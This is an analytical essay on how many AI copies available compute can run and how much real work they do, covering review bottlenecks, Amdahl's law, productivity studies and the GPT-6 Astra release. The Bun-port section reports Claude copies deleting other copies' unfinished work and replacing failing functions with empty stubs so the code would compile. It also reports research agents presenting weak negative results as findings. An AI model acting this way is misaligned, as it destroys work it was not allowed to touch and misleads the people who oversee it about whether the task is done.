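Two models with the same average quality can therefore have very different costs. If a model succeeds 80% of the time and its failures are files that won't open, checking might cost $5, for a total of $55 per task. Another model with the same success rate would cost $286 per task if its failures look like good work.

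Even in the favourable case, where the expected cost is $90, people still do $80 worth of work on each task, which is 40% of the original labour. Half of that work is checking and half is redoing failures. An employer with ten people on this work could keep four, or keep all ten and take on two and a half times as many tasks.

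## How many copies the training compute could run

If a 1e26 FLOP training run produced a system that could do a person's job, its effect on the economy would depend heavily on the number of copies. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, and every copy starts with everything the model learned. Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands to billions of copies, partly because they start from very different amounts of compute.

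### Karnofsky's several hundred million

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI with only human-level ability could be dangerous because there could be so many copies of it. He imagined that around 2036 someone would build a system able to do anything a person working remotely can do. The computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times as many workers as Google or Intel employs, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and they could find ways to run more copies on each chip.

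The calculation is in a footnote. Karnofsky assumed a training run of 1e30 FLOP and a running speed of 1e14 FLOP/s:

1e30 FLOP / 1e14 FLOP/s = 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years

Both numbers come from Cotra's framework, adjusted for an early arrival date. The running speed is a tenth of her central estimate. The training run is ten times what she expected a developer to be able to afford in 2036, and 10,000 times 1e26 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour it would cost about $1.4 trillion, and finishing it in 90 days would take about 320 million H100s.

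A training run uses up its compute, so the claim is about how many copies an equal amount of compute could run afterward. A developer that owns its chips only has to keep them running, while one that rented them has to pay again.

Other versions of the claim start from the chips in a training cluster. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that clusters around 2027 will be able to run millions of copies of a much more capable model.

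The figure of 300,000 copies for GPT-4 passes a rough check. The 25,000 A100 chips that reportedly trained it would deliver 2.3e18 to 3.9e18 useful FLOP/s, and 300,000 copies would produce about 4 million tokens a second. At that rate, the chips could run a model with 300 to 500 billion active parameters, which is a plausible size for GPT-4. But neither one copy of GPT-4 nor 300,000 could do an office worker's job.

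### The same calculation at 1e26 FLOP

At 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 1e26 FLOP would run one copy for 1e11 seconds, or about 3,200 copies for a year. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so together they would work as many hours as about 14,000 employees.

Language models running at a human pace use less compute than that. A dense model with 0.91 trillion parameters takes about 1.8e12 FLOP per token, so 1e26 FLOP would generate about 55 trillion tokens. At ten tokens a second, a 2,000-hour working year comes to 72 million tokens, so the total is about 760,000 worker-years.

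There is a shortcut for this calculation. Training takes 6N operations for each of D tokens, while inference takes 2N, so a model's training compute is always enough to run it for 3D tokens. The sparse model described earlier, with DeepSeek-V3's proportions, trains on 82 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion and can produce more than four times as many:

| What runs on 1e26 FLOP | Tokens produced | Worker-years at 10 tokens a second | Worker-years if work takes 100 times more tokens |
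|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 0.91 trillion parameters | 55 trillion | 760,000 | 7,600 |
| Sparse model, 0.2 trillion active parameters | 245 trillion | 3.4 million | 34,000 |
| Brain-like system at 1e15 FLOP/s | | 14,000 | |

The last column matters because ten tokens a second is only about 450 words a minute, and an agent doing a real task may need more than that to read long files, write out its reasoning and retry after failures. If an hour's work takes 100 times as many tokens as ten a second would supply, the dense model's total falls from 760,000 worker-years to 7,600. All these totals assume that the model can do the work.

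### Why cheaper training means fewer copies

The number of copies depends on the ratio between training compute and running speed:

copies for one year = training compute / (running speed × 3.2e7 seconds)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Running speed (FLOP/s) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 1e14 | 320 million |
| 1e30 | 1e15 | 32 million |
| 1e26 | 1e14 | 32,000 |
| 1e26 | 1e15 | 3,200 |
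| 1e24 | 1e15 | 32 |

The last row is for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, close to the scenario Byrnes explored. Training it would take one lifetime of brain computation, or 32 years at the speed of one brain. The same compute would run one copy for 32 years or 32 copies for a year. Karnofsky's population is so large because he assumed training is extremely inefficient compared with running the finished system.

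The world could run far more than a few thousand copies, however, because a training run that needs little compute uses only a small part of the chips that exist. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. At 4e14 useful FLOP/s per H100 equivalent, these chips could perform 1e26 FLOP in less than five hours. If arithmetic were the only limit, they could continuously run about 6 million brain-like copies at 1e15 FLOP/s each, or 330 million copies of the dense model at ten tokens a second each.

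The stock has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If 1e26 FLOP were enough for human-level ability, the number of copies would therefore depend on how many of these chips developers could get, and hardly at all on the size of the training run.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts from a leading company's stock of chips and projects that, by the end of 2027, the company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. This projection depends on large improvements in algorithms during that year.

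### Epoch AI's digital workers

In autumn 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, counting only work that OpenAI's models could already do. It started with two estimates of how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. The first was based on computing capacity. OpenAI had roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, enough for about 1e25 FLOP a day. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for developers' use, the total is 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

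Turning tokens into workers is harder. Epoch AI tried a comparison with human thought, at 380 words a minute for eight hours, and a comparison with GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks:

| Basis | Tokens for one person's working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |

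The combined estimate is about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI calls it a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. Dividing the same compute by 1e15 FLOP/s per brain would give about 100,000 workers, so the answer changes about 70-fold depending on whether the calculation is based on brain compute or on tokens.

The token rates from METR's tasks give a better estimate of how much work 1e26 FLOP could do. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day and 250 working days a year, the dense model's 55 trillion tokens would cover about 27,000 to 270,000 worker-years. The hundredfold adjustment in the earlier table is therefore severe for hour-long software tasks, though other work could need more tokens.

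OpenAI's inference chips could perform 1e26 FLOP every ten days. This is why Epoch AI could estimate millions of digital workers running on a model that probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. The estimate covers a company's whole inference fleet, so it doesn't show how many workers the compute from one training run could support.

A second estimate covers the whole industry. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) took the shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, expected from 2025 through 2027 and converted them into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They count as one agent each unbroken session with the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

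Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Because a week has 168 hours, agents running nonstop would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and these would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

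Li and Bye estimate how many hours of AI labour the chips could supply if someone had a use for that labour, not how much work would be finished. The estimate doesn't require a human-level model. They note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality varies, and that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips.

### Training once and running many copies

Being able to copy a model also changes how much a developer should spend on training it. Epoch AI argues that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies. It can also train a better model, so that every copy needs less computation to do the same work.

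Epoch AI puts this in a formula:

output ∝ I × T^c

I is inference compute and T is training compute. The exponent c measures how much inference a developer can save by training more. If c is 1, ten times the training compute lets a model produce the same output with a tenth of the inference. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests values around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Starting from 1e26 FLOP for each, the formula gives:

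| Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Output if c = 1 | Output if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | 1e26 | 1 | 1 |
| 1e26 | 2e26 | 2 | 2 |
| 2e26 | 1e26 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2e26 | 2e26 | 4 | 2.8 |

Developers can use more compute in training so that each use of the model takes less. One way is to train a smaller model on more text than would be best if only training compute mattered. Another is distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers. Sampling many answers and choosing the best, as o3 did on ARC-AGI-1, makes the opposite trade by using more compute when the model runs instead of more in training.

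This gives a developer a reason to train beyond 1e26 FLOP even if 1e26 is enough. If it expects to use 1e27 FLOP running a model for customers, and c is 1, another 1e26 FLOP of training would halve the inference compute, saving 5e26 FLOP. The model people use could therefore be smaller than the first one to reach human level, and take less compute to run but more to train.

Training and inference compute can typically be traded for each other over only a few factors of ten, and no amount of training can reduce the computation for a task to zero. Epoch AI's argument accounts for the first limit, because training and inference can grow together without either becoming much larger than the other. Epoch AI expects the second limit to end the increasing returns eventually.

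Epoch AI also applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI makes computer chips and all the output goes into making more chips. Growth speeds up because each doubling of chips also improves the models that make them. Epoch AI acknowledges that this scenario is unrealistic, since the chips never wear out and output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

I × T^c depends most on that last assumption. Twice as many copies can answer twice as many customer emails, because no email depends on another, but they may not be able to finish one research project in half the time. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argued that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress could be limited by how well people and AI systems can divide work, coordinate it and combine the results.

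### Memory as well as arithmetic

Counting FLOP assumes that chips always have the data they need to keep calculating, but they must first hold the model's parameters in memory. At two bytes each, 0.91 trillion parameters take up 1.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 23 H100s.

Each copy doesn't need its own 23 chips, because copies on the same set of chips share the parameters, and the chips can read each parameter once and use it for many sessions. But each session has its own context, the text it is working with, and the chips must store data about that text and read it again for each new token. Long sessions can fill the memory well before they use all of the chips' arithmetic capacity.

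If each token of context takes 100 kilobytes and each agent has 262,000 tokens of context, one session takes 26 gigabytes. A set of 32 H100s has 2.56 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for 28 sessions after loading the parameters. The 32,000 chips that could complete a 1e26 FLOP run in 90 days would form 1,000 such sets and run 28,000 copies at once. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, the same chips could run 700,000 copies at ten tokens a second.

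Memory is therefore a strong objection to simple FLOP counts, and Epoch AI's methods have moved towards measuring it. Its digital-worker estimate accounts for memory only indirectly, by assuming that chips run at 5% to 30% of peak speed during inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory, chip-to-chip links and FLOP/s. According to the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the new index assumes that agents store 262,000 tokens of context and process about 1,000 new tokens per request.

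Better hardware is easing the memory limit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6x. According to the Russian report, one GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200 in Epoch AI's model, but the next generation should increase capacity only about 2.2x further. When Epoch AI checked its capacity model against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the expected throughput.

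Context length can change these counts as much as the choice of chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 in a benchmark from Artificial Analysis. At that rate, the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need about 33 million chips. But NVIDIA describes sessions averaging about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the context in Epoch AI's index. Agents on longer projects would each need more memory, so the same chips would run fewer of them.

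### What a token is worth

Tokens are a poor measure of work, though they are easy to count. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than a person's thinking time would imply, but several times more on METR's tasks. Quartz cites a study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times more tokens than code reasoning and chat. A company's token count can therefore rise enormously when customers switch from chatbots to agents, without a similar rise in useful work.

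Failed attempts use tokens too. Claude Fable 5 completed about 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so most of its tokens there went into work that a client would have rejected.

Counting completed tasks would be better, but someone often has to check which tasks are complete. GDPval's rate is 109 minutes of review for about seven hours of work. At that rate, checking everything that OpenAI's 7 million digital workers produced would take about 1.8 million people. Checking the output of the 140 million full-time equivalents at the low end of Epoch AI's industry estimate would take 36 million people, more than a third of the number of knowledge workers in the United States.

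These counts overestimate the reviewers needed for work that software can check, such as code with good tests. For other work, the number of qualified reviewers could limit how many copies an employer can use, even if chips were free.

### Who gets the chips

A developer can run copies of its best model on only some of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for training and experiments. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute that year.

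Existing customers also want the capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand at current prices is between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and is growing roughly tenfold each year. If arithmetic were the only limit, the world's chips in January 2026 could have produced about 3.3 billion tokens a second from the dense 0.91-trillion-parameter model. Many customers use smaller models that need less compute, but there was no large stock of idle chips available for human-level AI.

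Employers using a system able to do whole jobs could outbid most other users for chips. Even if the system needed 100 times as many tokens as in the simple calculation, matching one worker's output would take about 4.6 H100s and cost $14 an hour at $3 per chip-hour. An employer who now pays someone $50 an hour could pay up to about $11 per chip-hour before the person became cheaper. Such bids would draw chips away from less valuable uses and encourage companies to build more, but they would also make the copies more expensive to run.

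Demand could instead be the tighter limit. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, but the leading developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold annually. Prices are also unlikely to hold, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. If agents still fail at most complete jobs, companies could have far more of them than anyone wants to use.

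### Copies that make the same mistakes

A million copies of one model can add less as reviewers or researchers than a million people would, even if each copy is as able as a person. The copies have the same parameters, so they tend to have the same gaps in knowledge and be misled by the same things, while people differ in training, experience and habits.

If 101 people vote on a question and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if 101 copies of a model always give the same answer, and that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Real copies fall in between, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random. Still, GPT-5's repeated failures on the same METR tasks suggest that copies can share many of their errors.

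The same problem affects checking. If a reviewer misses one mistake in ten, a second, equally accurate and independent reviewer reduces that to one in a hundred, but a second copy that misses the same mistakes adds nothing. This matters most when an employer wants AI to replace the human reviewers that millions of agents would otherwise need.

Developers can make copies less likely to share mistakes by giving them different instructions, sources and tools, or by using another company's model as the reviewer. Automatic tests help more, because they don't depend on a model's judgment. People also share mistakes, especially if they studied the same textbooks. A fair comparison would give two copies and two human experts the same work and measure how often each pair misses the same error.

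Because the copies share parameters, a developer can fix a mistake in all of them with one update, whereas an employer would have to retrain people one by one. Until someone finds the mistake, though, it can appear in every office that uses the model.

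## Speed and numbers in software and AI research

More copies of a model do little to speed up work in which each step depends on the one before, such as a long mathematical proof. That work needs faster individual copies, which cost more to run. Neither speed nor numbers help much if a project still has to wait for people. Software developers who use AI now write far more code but release only somewhat more software. Anthropic, which uses thousands of agents in its research, has found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development.

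### Why faster copies cost more

For each token a model generates, the chips must read its parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second. The dense model described earlier has 1.8 terabytes of parameters, and 32 H100s take about 17 milliseconds to read them. A copy running on those chips can therefore produce at most about 59 tokens a second.

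Serving more customers at once spreads the cost of reading the parameters, but it slows each session down, because the chips have to read every session's context as well. These are the ideal figures for the 32 chips at $3 per chip-hour, if each session has 262,000 tokens of context:

| Sessions sharing the chips | Tokens a second for each session | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | $460 |
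| 7 | 54 | $71 |
| 28 | 42 | $23 |

A customer who has the chips to herself gets her answer 1.4 times faster than if she shared them with 27 others, but she costs 20 times as much to serve. To go much faster than 58 tokens a second, a developer has to split the parameters among more chips so that each chip reads fewer of them. The chips must then exchange results for every token, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed.

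Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at six times the price, $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Smaller models and different chips can be much faster. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model released the same month, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, which keep the parameters in much faster memory.

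Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If people think at 380 words a minute, as Epoch AI assumed, that is about 84 to 840 tokens a second, which some models can reach on current hardware. But a model may need more tokens for a task than a person's thoughts would fill. By Epoch AI's estimates, one working day of METR's software tasks takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens. At 840 tokens a second, one copy of the model would produce them in 16 minutes to 2.6 hours, 3 to 30 times faster than a person working eight hours.

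### The part of the job that stays slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code and 20 spent deciding what to build and checking the result. If AI writes the code 50 times faster, the 80 hours shrink to 1.6 and the whole project takes 21.6 hours, which is about 4.6 times faster.

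| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 50 times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 2x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 14x | 20x |

When AI does half the job, there is almost no reason to make it more than ten times faster. Extending AI from 80% to 95% of the job speeds up the whole job much more than making the AI instant at 80%.

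Some delays don't depend on how fast people work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays Anthropic's example that no amount of intelligence can quickly reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

The same formula covers extra copies if p is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves. In practice the gains are usually smaller, because workers duplicate each other's efforts, wait for shared equipment and spend time combining results. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the rate of progress grows as N^λ, where N is the number of workers and λ is below 1. If λ were 0.5, 100 copies would make progress 10 times faster than one copy, and 10,000 copies would make it 100 times faster. λ is unknown for AI research agents, and it could be lower than for people if copies tend to have the same ideas.

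Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same job. But when part of the work becomes much faster, they may take on projects they would otherwise have skipped. Total output can then rise a lot even though the old projects take nearly as long as before.

### Eleven days to port Bun

Bun is a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator describes using Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days.

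Anthropic bought Bun in 2025 and Sumner works there, so this is a company's account of its own model, but outsiders can check some of it. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that his own installation of Claude Code contained a Bun version number newer than any official release.

Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and saved the answers as a guide for the other copies. After a trial on three files, the workflows translated all 1,448. One copy wrote each translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it. Other workflows then fixed about 16,000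 compilation errors and worked through the tests until all of them passed.

The speed came from running many copies at once. Together they produced 690 million output tokens in 11 days, or about 730 a second. Divided among 64 copies, that is about 11 tokens a second each, not much faster than Epoch AI's figure for human thought. At times fewer than 64 copies were running, so the active ones were faster than this, but they also spent time waiting for tests and recovering from crashes.

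Several things made this an unusually good project for AI. The old program specified exactly what each new file had to do, so nobody had to decide what to build. The work also came in pieces that many copies of the AI could do at once. Most importantly, Bun already had tests that made over a million checks, and they worked on the Rust version without translation because they were in TypeScript. A team building a new product has no finished program to copy and has to write the tests too.

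Even so, within minutes of starting on the full set of files, some copies ran commands that set aside or deleted other copies' unfinished work, and Sumner had to ban those commands. Later, when he wanted the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting the instructions when something went wrong.

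The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation of the code took about two days. Most of the time went into making the code work, so if Claude had written the first translation instantly, the port would still have taken nine days, a speedup of only 1.2 times.

The tests missed some problems. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Many broke because of code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

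At Anthropic's public prices, the tokens would have cost about $165,000. That total is consistent with prices of $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million new input tokens and $1 per million input tokens the model had already processed. At those prices, input accounted for about four-fifths of the cost. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. By that estimate, the port was 33 times faster and, not counting Sumner's own time, cheaper if each engineer costs more than $55,000 a year.

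He also writes that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it couldn't pause bug fixes and new features for a year. The port therefore made a new project possible instead of replacing three engineers.

### Twice the code changes, 30% more releases

Most programming is less clearly defined than a translation. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests.

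Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Company-wide changes could explain part of the rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46, with most of the gain coming from continued use rather than the initial switch. Two stricter statistical methods give average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

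The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI helped much less in older projects, where output rose by 12%, possibly by chance, than in projects started since 2022, where it rose by about 44%. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He et al. treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

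The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in public AI research code from 224 organisations, pull requests with traces of AI were somewhat less likely to get a human review, though the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. Review has also become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

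A company can avoid that bottleneck by having AI review code, or by reviewing less. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, or in quick follow-up fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it wouldn't reveal code that is hard to maintain, or mistakes missed by both the AI copies that write the code and those that review it.

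A pull request also isn't a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using it. With every generation of tools up to autonomous agents, the increases were:

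| Measure | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Code commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing a program. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at 1 or above, enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

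A simplified version of their model shows how strict 0.25 is. If code and human effort have equal weight, and x is how many times more code AI produces, the output relative to before is

(½ × x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

For x = 2.8 this gives 1.24, and even with unlimited code it never exceeds 1.26. With an elasticity of 1, 2.8 times as much code would multiply output by 1.67. Demirer and colleagues use several stages with different weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism, which is similar to the one in Amdahl's law.

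Counting releases may understate the benefit, since each release could contain more improvements than before. However, although more new apps are appearing in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps could be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, so it would largely miss any gains there.

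### AI research

AI companies are the most enthusiastic users of their own agents, and their figures for research are the hardest to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. In one test it describes, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

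The 52x figure is Anthropic's own measurement of the speedup in training code, not in research. If running such code took up 20% of a project's time, a 52-fold speedup would make the whole project about 1.24 times faster. Like the Bun port, the test has a fixed goal and an automatic check, and it doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to work on.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also reported about 30,000 agents running, but found no sustained twofold acceleration.

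These figures are consistent. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. Running more agents on the same 26% wouldn't help, but agents could help by running useful experiments that nobody had time for before.

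OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Some of those tasks may not be well defined, so the estimate doesn't contradict the claim, but anyone relying on the intern would still have to check its work.

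In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report an outside test of the less defined part of research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

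They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, fixing problems with rented chips and writing up the results. This surprised most of the colleagues whom Kirgis et al. had asked for predictions. The original authors also found the initial ideas similar to their own. But the agents dropped their best ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the negative results as findings.

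Faster agents or more copies of them would probably not have saved these papers. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model use. One planned to explore different approaches for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Generating tokens faster also wouldn't have shortened the experiments, one of which ran for nine hours on three chips.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Neither model is the best of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The results also don't contradict OpenAI's claim about its intern, because that claim is about well-defined tasks, which don't require the judgment that these agents lacked.

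Training may be able to fix this weakness. The agents had other copies of themselves review their drafts. Over about 15 rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their scores in reinforcement learning, much as they use automatic tests for code. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

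## GPT-6 Astra: from high scores to limited deployment

A capable model affects jobs only once employers can get it and decide to use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with talk of artificial general intelligence. But it kept the model's strongest hacking abilities from most customers, and within days it stopped selling one of its subscriptions. The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed OpenAI's safety tests and never went on sale.

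### What OpenAI claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Reports differ on the company's official position. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling it AGI.

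OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The evidence at Astra's launch was mostly test scores and demonstrations, including near-perfect results on very hard mathematics problems and on ARC-AGI-3. Computer use is closer to the work the charter describes. Astra operates ordinary programs through the screen, as a person does, so it doesn't need a special connection to each one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much faster, but someone would still have to find and fix a lot of its work.

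Brockman's case is stronger than the Nature article's in one respect, because the results came from a single model. But none of those results compares Astra with workers across most occupations, which the charter's definition requires. Outsiders also can't attribute Astra's success to a training run of any particular size, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the run used.

ARC Prize was enthusiastic about Astra but did not call it AGI. In a statement that OpenAI published at launch, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt said the model had effectively reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 and praised its ability to explore unfamiliar environments and learn from them efficiently. His human-level claim covers one set of games, not most human work. In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the AGI label. In the reply to the Nature article, he and his co-writers had favoured a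 definition based on achieving goals in many different environments, so a high score in one kind of environment would not be enough.

### A model too good at hacking to release in full

OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity abilities in Astra, and on September 1 it confirmed them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

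Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment, it wrote an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

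OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, then to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the version on sale could do defensive work, such as checking code for security problems, but could not create attacks. At first, only a small group of testers got the advanced functions, which OpenAI planned to offer to more security teams later.

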